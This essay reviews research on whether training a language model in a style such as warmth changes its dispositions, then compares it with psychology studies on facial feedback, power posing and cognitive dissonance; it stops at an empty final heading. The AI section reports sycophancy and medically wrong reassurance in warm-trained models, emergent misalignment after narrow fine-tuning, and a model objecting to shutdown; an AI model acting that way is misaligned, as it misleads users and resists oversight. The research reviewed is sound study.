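# Does training a language model on a style of expression change its dispositions?

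## What it means for style to change a disposition

Developers train AI assistants to sound warm or blunt, playful or calm, usually late in development, when the model already has most of its knowledge and skills. Before release, they need to know whether this training changes only how the assistant sounds or also how it acts, for example by making it agree with mistaken users more often or give up sooner on hard questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, observe that developers treat persona training as a separate goal, as if conversational style had no bearing on a system's core properties. Psychologists have long argued over similar questions about people, such as whether a posed smile lifts the mood and whether someone who acts out an attitude comes to hold it.

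### How developers train a style into a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a reply by picking one token after another from those probabilities. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people. This is called pre-training. They then turn the resulting model into an assistant, which is called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

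The simplest kind of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with example replies, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those replies more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used a variant in which the model wrote four answers to each question and training favoured those that scored above the rest. Unlike SFT, which trains the model to copy wording that someone else supplied, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the scorer rewards, including behaviour the developer didn't intend.

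Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds a product BA (up to a scaling factor) to a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Researchers can detach the adapter to recover the original model, or train several adapters on one model and compare them. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation starts, can also change style without any training.

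Researchers often grade thousands of replies with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads a question and a reply and returns a score, or picks the better of two replies. Judges cost little to run, but they are especially problematic in research on style.

### Style, surface markers and dispositions

Style is how something is said (tone, word choice, register), as distinct from the facts or advice conveyed. Computer scientists who build systems to rewrite text in a new style need a more exact definition. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of that work, describes the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), where t is the original text, s is the desired stylistic attribute and t′ is the new text. A good t′ has the new style, reads as though a person wrote it and has content similar to the original's. The survey qualifies this last requirement with "for some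 definition of 'similar'", and choosing that definition is most of the difficulty.

A surface marker is a feature of wording that readers associate with a trait, such as swearing with roughness or endearments with warmth. Programs can count markers, and *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) models literary style as counts of markers such as personal pronouns, prepositions and punctuation. According to the overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024), some restyling systems assume that each token carries either style or content, never both. This assumption is roughly right for "please" but fails for "unfortunately", which also tells the reader that the writer considers the news bad. An older review, also called *Text Style Transfer* (2020), says it is arguable whether sentiment counts as style, even though turning positive text into negative text is one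 of the field's most popular benchmarks. Changing "the food was good" to "the food was awful" changes what the reader learns about the restaurant.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike those in training. The technical literature often calls this a "propensity", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) takes to mean a systematic tendency. To show how this differs from a capability, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. Such a system may do badly at a persuasion task because of that low tendency, not because it lacks skill.

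*EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with five persona prompts each. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in scores, and the model explained the other 21%. So models do have tendencies that persist when the role changes, but the result of a single test mostly reflects the role.

Observing a model's behaviour is a much better way to learn its tendencies than asking it about them. Stated preferences often differ from behaviour, in people and in language models, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a recent move towards recording what models choose in detailed scenarios. Self-reports are even less reliable for studying the effects of style training, because training a model to talk about itself in a new way changes its self-descriptions almost by definition.

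### One medical answer in four styles

Suppose a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It cannot, and the user should call an ambulance.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | No. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance immediately. |
| Warm | I'm so glad you asked. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, so please call an ambulance immediately. |
| Profane | Hell no. Coughing won't stop a damn heart attack. Call a bloody ambulance immediately. |
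| Self-doubting | I think coughing probably doesn't stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance immediately. |

All four answers give the same fact and the same advice, so they differ only in style. A small change would be enough to make them differ in substance too.

Adding "try not to worry, you'll be fine" to the warm answer would give it a prognosis. Real training data can have the same problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, preprint) includes the instructions GPT-4o received for rewriting replies in a warm style. It had to preserve all factual details, but also offer sincere reassurance and validate the user's feelings. Usually both are possible, but they conflict when a frightened user believes something false. One warm-trained model, answering a question about a drug's side effects, remarked "It's such a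 relief to have a diagnosis, though", a judgement about the patient's situation that a neutral answer would have no reason to contain. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary, which has the same title as the 2026 article, quotes another warm-trained model's answer to the coughing question. That model found it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", which is medically wrong.

The profane answer goes beyond style for a different reason. "Call an ambulance, you moron" has the same medical content as before, but it insults the user, which is a way of treating them as well as a way of talking.

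Self-doubt is the hardest of the four to classify. Linguists treat a hedge such as "probably" as lowering the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim. Datta and Baitalik (2026) adopt this view in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*. It works for the sentence about coughing but less well for advice, since "maybe you could call an ambulance" is weaker advice than "call an ambulance", and a person with chest pain might act on it differently. "I'm useless at medical questions" makes a new claim about the speaker, and a model that moves from there to "I don't know" has stopped giving the answer.

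### From restyled answers to claims about oneself

Experiments in this field start from different points on that slope, and those that train on restyled answers start closest to pure style. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 assistant replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep each reply's meaning. Researchers can add swearing to ordinary answers in the same way.

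Expressing a taste is close to having a style but differs from it, because the taste is the content of the reply. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on replies to open questions about topics such as music and architecture, where each reply named something generally unpopular. This content was harmless and didn't go against anything the user asked for.

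First-person reactions come further along. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote short replies reacting to everyday events, such as a late bus, in the voice of someone with one fixed belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. They used about 343 replies per belief. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies, so a reader would have to infer the belief from how the speaker reacts.

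In the most extreme cases, researchers train the model to make explicit claims about itself. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it says it is conscious and has feelings. Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness in reply to questions such as "Do you fear death?"

An experiment's position on this scale limits what we can conclude from it. If a model makes more factual errors after training on answers whose tone was changed but whose content was preserved, tone is a strong candidate for the cause. When a model trained to say it has feelings then objects to being shut down, the objection may simply follow from its new claims, so the result is weak evidence about tone.

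### What can happen after training

A developer might train an assistant to be warm in medical conversations. The warmth may stay there, so that the assistant still reviews code as drily as before. Or it may spread to code reviews and legal summaries, becoming a stable habit of speech without changing the quality of the reviews. Developers worry about a third outcome, in which the assistant's conduct changes in a way that has no obvious connection with the style, such as endorsing false claims or declining questions it could answer.

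It is easy to find cases where the effects of training on a style spread beyond the training context. Wu and colleagues trained their models under a system prompt about an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Under a standard assistant prompt, or none, the shift in the models' questionnaire answers was still 44–88% as large. The models' conduct changed too. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. Woodruff reports a more alarming result. After GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular tastes, an average of 15.9% of its answers were misaligned. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples leads to broadly harmful or hostile answers.

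Distinguishing spread from changed conduct sometimes requires judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues expected warm models to be less accurate because warm wording in human writing tends to go with not contradicting people. On that view, agreeing with a false claim is part of warmth in the training text, so one could call the result "more warmth" instead of a separate change. The distinction matters for explaining the effect, but much less to a user who has just received bad medical advice.

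Intuition does not reliably predict which outcome will occur. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* recounts that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data would cause emergent misalignment.

### What a sound test needs

The training replies in the two conditions should differ only in style, which is hard to arrange. Datta and Baitalik tested whether an LLM judge marks down correct answers for hedging. In an 80-item pilot, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. They then noticed that some of their Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. With the templates repaired and 5,120 items, the judge accepted 99.84% of assertive answers and 99.92% of hedged ones, so much of the 35-point gap had come from faulty wording. Experiments that have a model rewrite thousands of replies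 run the same risk. Ibrahim and colleagues manually checked 50 rewritten replies, but a check of that size will catch only common faults.

Fine-tuning has side effects of its own, so the right comparison is with a tone-neutral control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the style. In Wu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on neutral replies, which expressed no emotion, raised the models' choice of "worthy" answers on the questionnaire by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points. If they had compared the "worthy" models only with the untrained ones, all of that increase would have looked like an effect of the "worthy" training data.

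Several studies compare a style with its opposite instead of with a neutral style. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned some models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. Ishikawa and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, having found that extra training generally made their models worse whatever the task. Using an opposite style helps separate the effects of the training content from the damage that fine-tuning itself causes. But a gap between a warm model and a cold one could come from a change in either, so the comparison also needs the original model. Ibrahim and colleagues included it, and they acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

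Testing whether style changes a disposition requires an outcome measure that does not itself score style. If an LLM judge rates a swearing model as less aligned, the model may have become worse, or the judge may be penalizing the swearing. Studies have found that style can sway LLM judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them pairs of answers with identical content, one with formatting such as headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. On a 30-pair subsample, four of the five chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. In Datta and Baitalik's final benchmark, when two answers were equally correct, the judge picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges gave style more weight than factuality and safety.

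Questions with checkable answers reduce the problem, since the judge only has to compare a reply with a known answer. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues had people annotate 470 of the outputs to check GPT-4o's grading. Wu and colleagues needed no judge for their questionnaire because the model generated no text. They gave it six fixed replies and counted the one with the highest average log-probability per token as its choice.

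**Settings unlike training.** A questionnaire that resembles the training data mostly measures how well the model learned that data. Wu and colleagues' main analysis left out the questionnaire level they had trained on directly, and two more of the eight levels because the training prompts overlapped with them. Unfamiliar settings introduce distribution shift, a mismatch between the training examples and the test tasks. A model fine-tuned on short, chatty replies may do badly on a long technical problem because it has learned to be brief, whatever its tone. A tone-neutral control trained on replies of the same length would have the same mismatch, so any remaining difference between the two models is better evidence about the effect of style.

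## Do facial expressions and postures change how people feel?

The idea that expression shapes feeling goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who wrote that "even the simulation of an emotion tends to arouse it in our minds". In 1884 William James went further, proposing that "we feel sorry because we cry, angry because we strike". *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* quotes both passages. Coles (2020), in *Face and Feeling*, describes James's account as a sequence in which an event changes the body and we recognise the resulting sensations as an emotion.

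The facial-feedback hypothesis is that a person's facial expression influences the emotion they feel. Coles gives practical reasons for studying the face instead of, say, the heart. Researchers can't distinguish happiness from fear or sadness by heart rate alone, whereas facial movements differ more between emotions. Most people can also change their expression on request, safely and without equipment.

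### Amplifying a feeling or starting one

If expressions can start feelings, someone who scowls while alone in a quiet room should become a little angry. If expressions can only amplify feelings, the scowl should have no effect until something annoys them.

Theorists disagree about whether facial expressions can create emotions or only amplify existing feelings. Coles traces the amplifying view to Floyd Allport, who suggested in 1922 that the nervous system produces a general good or bad feeling, which facial expressions then turn into particular emotions. On this view, a scowl can turn an existing bad feeling into anger but can't produce anger from nothing. Other theorists hold that a facial expression triggers an inborn programme of emotional responses, in which case a scowl could produce anger by itself. A less bodily explanation, borrowed from self-perception theory, is that people notice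 they are smiling and infer that they are happy.

Most of the early experiments told participants which face to make and then asked how they felt. A 1984 review by James Laird suggested that the effect on mood was large and consistent. *The Role of Facial Response in the Experience of Emotion* (Matsumoto, 1987) argued that this conclusion was unwarranted, partly because it was unclear whether the posed faces were good stand-ins for real emotional expressions. A more obvious problem was that participants told to smile and then asked how happy they felt could guess what the researcher hoped to find.

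### The pen experiment

In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper published an experiment that got round this problem. They told 92 students that the study was about how people with injuries perform tasks using parts of the body they don't normally use. Some students held a pen between their teeth, which pulls the mouth into something like a smile. Others held it between their lips, which prevents a smile, and a third group held it in their non-dominant hand. They all then used the pen to rate how funny some cartoons were, from 0 to 9.

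The average rating was 5.14 with the pen in the teeth and 4.32 with it in the lips, a difference of 0.82 points. The result became a textbook example of facial feedback because participants apparently didn't know they were smiling. But Replication Index's *Fritz Strack's Self-Serving Biases in His Personal Account of the Failure* (2016) points out that the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that a study this small and noisy can't reliably estimate the size of an effect.

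Nobody directly repeated the experiment for almost three decades. Then Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran it in 17 laboratories. They fixed the protocol and analysis plan in advance and had 1,894 participants after exclusions. They changed the original procedure by using new cartoons that students had rated as moderately funny, giving the instructions by video to limit contact with the experimenter, and asking participants how amused they felt instead of how funny the cartoons were. They also filmed the participants to check that they held the pen correctly.

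The difference between the teeth and lips conditions was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction and eight in the opposite direction, which is about what chance would produce. None found a difference as large as the original. For each laboratory, Wagenmakers and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In all 17 laboratories the data were more likely if there was no effect, and in 13 they were more than three times as likely.

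Strack had supplied the original materials but declined to review the final protocol, and he raised objections afterwards. He pointed out that most of the participants were psychology students, who might have known about the famous study. The 14 laboratories that recruited from psychology courses found an average effect slightly below zero, while the other three found a small positive one. Strack also doubted whether cartoons from the 1980s would still work, and suggested that the camera had made people self-conscious and weakened their emotional responses.

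Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau answered these points in *Musings on Preregistration*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Participants in 2016 had found the cartoons about as funny as participants had in 1988. Strack chose to compare three laboratories with fourteen after seeing the results, which didn't vary much between laboratories anyway. And for prior knowledge to explain the failure, students would have had to know about the effect, hide that they knew, and be immune to it because they knew. This last reply also seems strong against similar objections about student samples, since later experiments found larger effects among people who suspected the hypothesis.

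### Did the camera suppress the effect?

The objection about the camera was easier to test. Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, repeated the pen experiment with 200 people in Israel, half of them facing a camera. They reasoned that people who feel observed pay less attention to signals from their own bodies. After exclusions, 166 people remained, about 40 in each of the four groups.

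Without a camera, average amusement was 5.75 with the pen in the teeth and 4.92 with it in the lips, almost the same gap as in 1988. With a camera, the averages were 5.21 and 5.15. Both the original study and its failed replication therefore appear to have been right.

But the evidence that the camera made the difference is much weaker. That claim requires the two gaps to differ from each other by more than chance would produce. Even with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, Noah and colleagues got p = .051. Wagenmakers and Gronau objected that this comparison was the only test in the preregistered analysis plan, and that a two-tailed test would give p > .10. Noah and colleagues replied that a one-tailed test was appropriate because they had predicted the direction in advance, and that their introduction had clearly set out the separate prediction for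 people without a camera. They also acknowledged in the article that comparing the gaps reliably would have taken more than 120 people per group.

Removing the camera also makes it harder to check how participants held the pen. Wagenmakers and Gronau report that the recordings in the 2016 replication showed many participants holding it wrongly. Noah and colleagues had to rely on participants' own accounts. Wagenmakers and Gronau concluded that the camera might matter, but that they would still bet against the pen effect with or without one.

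### What the wider literature shows

The pen experiment is only one test of facial feedback. Coles, Larsen and Lench (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the facial feedback literature*, combined 286 results from 138 studies and found a small effect that varied a great deal between studies. Phaf and Rotteveel (2023), in *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback*, report the overall effect as d = 0.20. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the expression shifted feelings by about a fifth of the normal spread between people.

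The facial feedback effect was 0.17 in studies whose participants knew about a camera and 0.24 in the others, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Cameras might weaken the effect slightly, but these figures give little reason to think they eliminate it.

The results on whether expressions start emotions or only amplify them went against the more cautious theory. The effect was 0.32 in studies where participants saw nothing emotional and 0.13 in studies where they saw emotional material, but these were mostly different experiments with different methods. Coles notes that only two earlier studies had varied the presence of emotional material within a single experiment, and neither found either effect. When he split the data by emotion, expressions appeared to start happiness, anger, disgust, fear and sadness, but after corrections for publication bias, only the result for sadness remained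 reasonably robust.

The main reason to be careful with the overall figure is publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results rather than negative ones. Coles, Larsen and Lench checked for it with three methods. None detected it in studies of how people felt, but all three detected it in studies that asked people to judge something else, such as how funny a cartoon was. Participants in the 1988 experiment made that kind of judgement. Coles also warns that such methods often miss bias, and that poorly designed studies could have inflated the average.

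Phaf and Rotteveel used the same collection of studies to propose another explanation for the failed replication. They suggest that a smile affects feeling mainly when it has a social meaning, so the experimenter's presence might have helped produce the 1988 result. Among studies that didn't mention emotion when manipulating the face, they found medium-sized effects when other people were present and small ones when participants were alone. They describe the analysis as exploratory and discuss an alternative explanation, that an experimenter in the room can unintentionally reveal what result they expect.

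### The Many Smiles Collaboration

Neither the replication nor the meta-analysis had settled the matter, so Coles brought together supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, to design an experiment they could agree on. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March et al., 2022) reports the results from 3,878 online participants in 19 countries.

Participants believed they were in a study of how movement and distraction affect arithmetic. They made a happy face and a neutral face for five seconds each, in random order, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each one. Some copied photographs of smiling actors, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held a pen in their teeth or lips. Half saw pleasant pictures while making the faces. Everyone also did filler tasks, such as tapping a leg, which made the cover story more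 believable.

The main analysis covered the 1,504 people who followed the instructions and showed no awareness of the hypothesis. On average, they were 0.31 points happier after making a happy face than after making a neutral one.

| Task | Happiness compared with neutral face | Happiness compared with filler task | How genuine the smile felt (1–7) | Awareness of the hypothesis (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
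| Copying a smile | +0.49 | +0.48 | 4.15 | 2.05 |
| Moving facial muscles | +0.40 | +0.20 | 3.91 | 2.28 |
| Pen in mouth | +0.04 | −0.15 | 2.98 | 1.75 |

The ratings of genuineness and awareness come from all 3,878 participants, while the comparison with filler tasks comes from people who saw no pictures. That comparison tested whether holding a blank face had made people less happy. It hadn't for those copying a smile. For those moving individual muscles, the benefit was smaller when measured against the filler task than against the blank face, so the blank face may account for some of it.

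Making a happy face raised participants' happiness whether or not they were looking at pleasant pictures, and the pictures didn't make the effect significantly larger. This is much better evidence that a smile can start a feeling, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see pictures or not. The finding may not apply equally to every emotion. In a smaller experiment for his dissertation, Coles found that scowling could start anger but found no evidence that it amplified anger people already felt.

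The effect of the pen task remained unclear. The main analysis moderately favoured no effect. When Coles and colleagues relaxed their exclusion rules, they found a difference of 0.14 points with very strong statistical support. But this analysis included participants who had some idea of the hypothesis, and the team had said in advance that it would treat such a test as less stringent. The task also differed from the 1988 version in several ways, including a shorter pose and a question about happiness instead of amusement.

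A pen might work less well than a deliberate smile for at least two reasons. Gripping it uses muscles involved in biting, so the resulting face may not be much like a smile. Or people may need to recognise that they are smiling before it affects them, which would fit the low ratings for genuineness. If so, keeping participants unaware that they were smiling made the pen experiment more persuasive but may also have removed most of the effect.

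### Could participants have guessed the hypothesis?

Demand characteristics, the cues that reveal to participants what a researcher expects, could easily produce a false positive here. Someone who has just copied a smile and is then asked how happy they feel may choose 4 instead of 3 to be helpful. Expectation could also work more like a placebo, so that a person who believes smiling lifts the mood actually feels better because of that belief rather than any signal from the face.

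Coles and colleagues excluded 46% of their participants for showing any awareness of the hypothesis. The effect was larger among people who were more aware, so guessing the hypothesis probably inflates it, but it also appeared among those who seemed completely unaware. Awareness also doesn't explain the differences between the tasks very well. Participants in the pen task were the least aware and showed the smallest effect, as one would expect if guessing were responsible. But those who copied a smile were less aware than those who moved individual muscles, and they showed a slightly larger effect.

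Excluding people who guess can't fully solve the problem, since some may have a suspicion they don't mention. A preprint, *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects*, reports a more direct approach in three experiments with 250, 192 and 131 students in the United States and Kenya. The researchers told some participants that posing would affect their emotions, told others that it wouldn't, and gave the rest no hypothesis. These instructions changed the size of the effect, but posing still influenced the reported emotions of participants who were told it wouldn't. Anyone in that group who only wanted to please the researchers should have reported no change, although some may have trusted the instructions less than the common belief that smiling helps.

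Efthimiou, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Smiling and Frowning Induced by Facial Neuromuscular Electrical Stimulation*, produced expressions without asking people to pose. They used electrodes on the faces of 58 people to stimulate either the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth or the one that pulls them down, for five seconds at a time. Participants believed the study was about how comfortable the stimulation was. They reported more positive feelings as the stimulation moved from the strongest frown to the strongest smile, even after the researchers accounted for discomfort. Emotional pictures that matched the expression increased the effect.

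This is useful evidence because the researchers controlled which muscles moved and for how long. It doesn't rule out guessing, as people can presumably tell when something is pulling their mouth into a smile. The movements were also small and involved only a few muscles around the mouth, a limitation that The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, mentions in its summary. But together with the experiments on expectations, this evidence makes it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect.

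Some recent work is less carefully controlled. Kravljaca and Stanley (2024), in *SMILE, YOU'LL FEEL BETTER*, asked young and older adults to pose happy, angry and neutral faces. Posing an angry face increased anger and reduced happiness in both age groups. But participants rated those same emotions before and during the pose, so they could easily have guessed what the study was about.

### Power posing

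Research on posture followed a similar course, but its early claims extended beyond feelings to hormones and decisions. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or contracted ones with their arms and legs drawn in. They reported that after two minutes, those in the expansive poses felt more powerful and were more willing to gamble. Their testosterone had also risen, and their cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, had fallen.

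Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Participants in expansive poses again said they felt more powerful, but the researchers found no effect on either hormone or willingness to take risks. The following year, Carney announced that she no longer believed power-pose effects were real.

Later meta-analyses also mostly support a stronger effect on what people report than on their behaviour or physiology. In 2017 Quentin Gronau and colleagues combined six preregistered studies and found very strong evidence that expansive poses make people feel more powerful. The evidence was only moderate when they left out participants who already knew about power posing, so expectations seem to matter here as well. In 2022 Robert Körner and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of posture and found robust effects on self-reports, less robust effects on behaviour, and no effect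 on physiological measures such as hormones.

Even the result for feelings is hard to interpret, because both the 2010 experiment and Ranehill's compared expansive poses with contracted ones and had no neutral group. The difference may come entirely from contracted poses making people feel weaker.

### How long the effects last

Nearly all of this evidence is about how people feel during a pose or immediately after it. Participants in the Many Smiles experiment held each face for five seconds. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which the effects of facial feedback faded after about four minutes. The effects are also modest. In the Many Smiles experiment, making a happy face raised happiness by about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photographs. Many of the collaborators doubted that smiling exercises would improve well-being much.

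Some researchers have looked for longer-lasting benefits, but the evidence is thin. Efthimiou and colleagues describe a study in which ten people with major depression improved after 10 to 40 sessions of electrical stimulation of their smile muscles. The study had no control group, so they might have improved without the stimulation.

Someone who feels slightly happier for a few minutes after copying a smile hasn't necessarily developed a more cheerful disposition, let alone become more agreeable or less honest, and these experiments didn't test how participants behaved in unrelated situations. Fine-tuning changes a model in a way that persists in every later conversation. The nearest human equivalent would be speaking or behaving in a particular way for so long that it might affect what a person believes about themselves.

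## Does acting out an attitude or trait make people adopt it?

People who argue in public for a view they don't hold often move a little towards it. Psychologists have known this since the 1950s and have disagreed about the cause for almost as long. Leon Festinger thought people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Daryl Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, much as they would infer a stranger's. Later researchers tested whether acting out a trait has a similar effect, for example by having people be as talkative as they could for a week.

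### Self-perception theory

Bem set out his theory in 1967 and restated it in 1972. Its first premise is that people come to know their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread might answer that he must, since he is always eating it.

Under the second premise, people rely on this kind of inference only to the extent that their inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem, quoted in Greenwald, 1975, *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*). Someone with a toothache knows that it hurts without having to notice themselves wincing. But a person asked about a planning law they have barely thought about may have little to consult except what they said about it last week. Bem argued that people in that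 position know no more about their own attitude than an outside observer would.

Observers also consider why people act. They infer that a friend who praises a coffee unprompted likes it, but they learn almost nothing about an actor's taste from praise in an advertisement, because the fee explains it. Bem thought people infer their own attitudes in the same way, so behaviour should change an attitude only when the behaviour has no obvious outside cause.

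In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this idea with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much of their free play time drawing as the others. On Bem's account, the reward gave them an outside reason for drawing, so they concluded that they liked it less. Other psychologists think the reward made the children feel controlled, and the experiment can't rule that out. But it measured what the children chose to do, while most research in this area relies on rating scales.

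It may even be enough for people to believe that they acted in a certain way. In *The cognitive impact of past behavior* (2000), experimenters led participants to think they had unknowingly expressed support for, or opposition to, comprehensive exams. This belief often influenced whether participants chose to repeat the supposed behaviour. They hadn't argued for either position, so they couldn't have persuaded themselves by arguing at the time. However, part of the influence came from participants thinking about the consequences of the behaviour, which is a less direct process than the inference Bem described.

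### The $1 and $20 experiment

According to Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to have thoughts that conflict. Someone who believes one thing but has publicly said the opposite has such a conflict, and one way to relieve the discomfort is to change the belief.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) treats the amount of dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with a particular thought and C is the total weight of those that fit with it. Suppose someone has told a stranger that a boring task was fun. Their knowledge that it was boring adds to D, and any payment for saying it was fun adds to C. If D is 4 and a small payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a large payment makes C equal to 12, the ratio is 0.25. The larger payment should therefore change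 the person's opinion less, whereas a simple theory of reward would predict a larger change.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford University spend half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant was unavailable. He offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He didn't ask the control group to do this. An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

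| Group | Students' own ratings, 1959 | Observers' estimates, Bem 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Told no one | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The students who received $1 rated the tasks significantly higher than either of the other groups. Two raters who didn't know what each student had been paid scored recordings of the conversations, and if anything they found the $20 students slightly more convincing. So the $1 students don't seem to have persuaded themselves by making a better case for the tasks.

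The evidence was modest, though, with only 20 students per group in the analysis. The $1 students also said they were more willing to take part in a similar experiment, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring, and another had asked for her phone number so that he could explain things later. Students like these may have been the least likely to change their minds, so excluding them could have exaggerated the effect.

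### Bem's reinterpretation

Bem argued that discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result. He played 75 students a recording about a man in one of the three conditions, 25 students per condition, and asked them to estimate how much the man had enjoyed the tasks. As the table shows, their estimates followed the same pattern as the original ratings. The students presumably felt no dissonance about a stranger's lie. They could have reasoned that a man who praises a task for $1 probably likes it, but may only want the money if he is paid $20.

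Critics replied that Bem's observers lacked a crucial piece of information. The original participants had just spent an hour on a boring task and presumably knew they had been bored. Bem and Keith McConnell responded with a 1970 experiment in which students wrote essays against their own views and then tried to recall their original views. The students tended to remember their earlier opinions as matching their new ones, so they may not have had those earlier opinions available as inner cues. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) later found that the results of simulations like Bem's depend on where the observers focus their attention. The simulations therefore show at most that self-observation could produce the pattern, not that it did so in 1959.

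### Where the two theories make different predictions

Researchers in the early 1970s tried to settle the dispute by reminding people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory predicted that a reminder would increase attitude change by making the conflict more noticeable, while self-perception theory predicted that it would reduce attitude change by strengthening the inner cue. One experiment supported the first prediction and another supported the second, but the experiments differed in when and how people were reminded.

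Greenwald argued that the theories hadn't made opposite predictions. A dissonance theorist could say that reminding people of their original attitude commits them to it and makes it harder to change. A self-perception theorist could say that behaviour is more revealing when it goes against a known attitude. In Greenwald's example, a priest known for opposing abortion carries a sign supporting it at a demonstration, and observers might infer that he now supports it more strongly than the other demonstrators do. Greenwald concluded that experiments measuring only attitudes couldn't show which theory was right, but he thought measures of bodily responses might test dissonance theory more strictly.

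Bodily responses can help distinguish Festinger's theory from Bem's, because only Festinger's requires discomfort. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those told the pill would make them tense changed their attitudes very little, apparently because they blamed it for their discomfort. A false explanation for tension probably wouldn't matter if the students were calmly observing their own behaviour, as Bem's theory suggests.

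Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, used the same method to argue that each theory was right about different situations. They distinguished between positions a person finds acceptable, even if not ideal, and positions the person rejects. Someone who favours a small tax rise might accept a moderate one but reject doubling taxes. Arguing for the moderate rise wouldn't cause much discomfort, but it could lead them to infer that they favour higher taxes than they had thought. Arguing for doubling taxes would create dissonance.

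The experimenters gave some participants an outside explanation for any tension they felt. Among these participants, those who endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than people who had little choice about what to endorse. Those who endorsed a position they found acceptable still changed their attitudes, which suggests that discomfort didn't cause their change. This compromise would explain why studies kept supporting both theories. But the experiment had only 48 participants, about eight in each of six conditions, so it is weak evidence for such an exact division.

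### A large replication of the essay experiment

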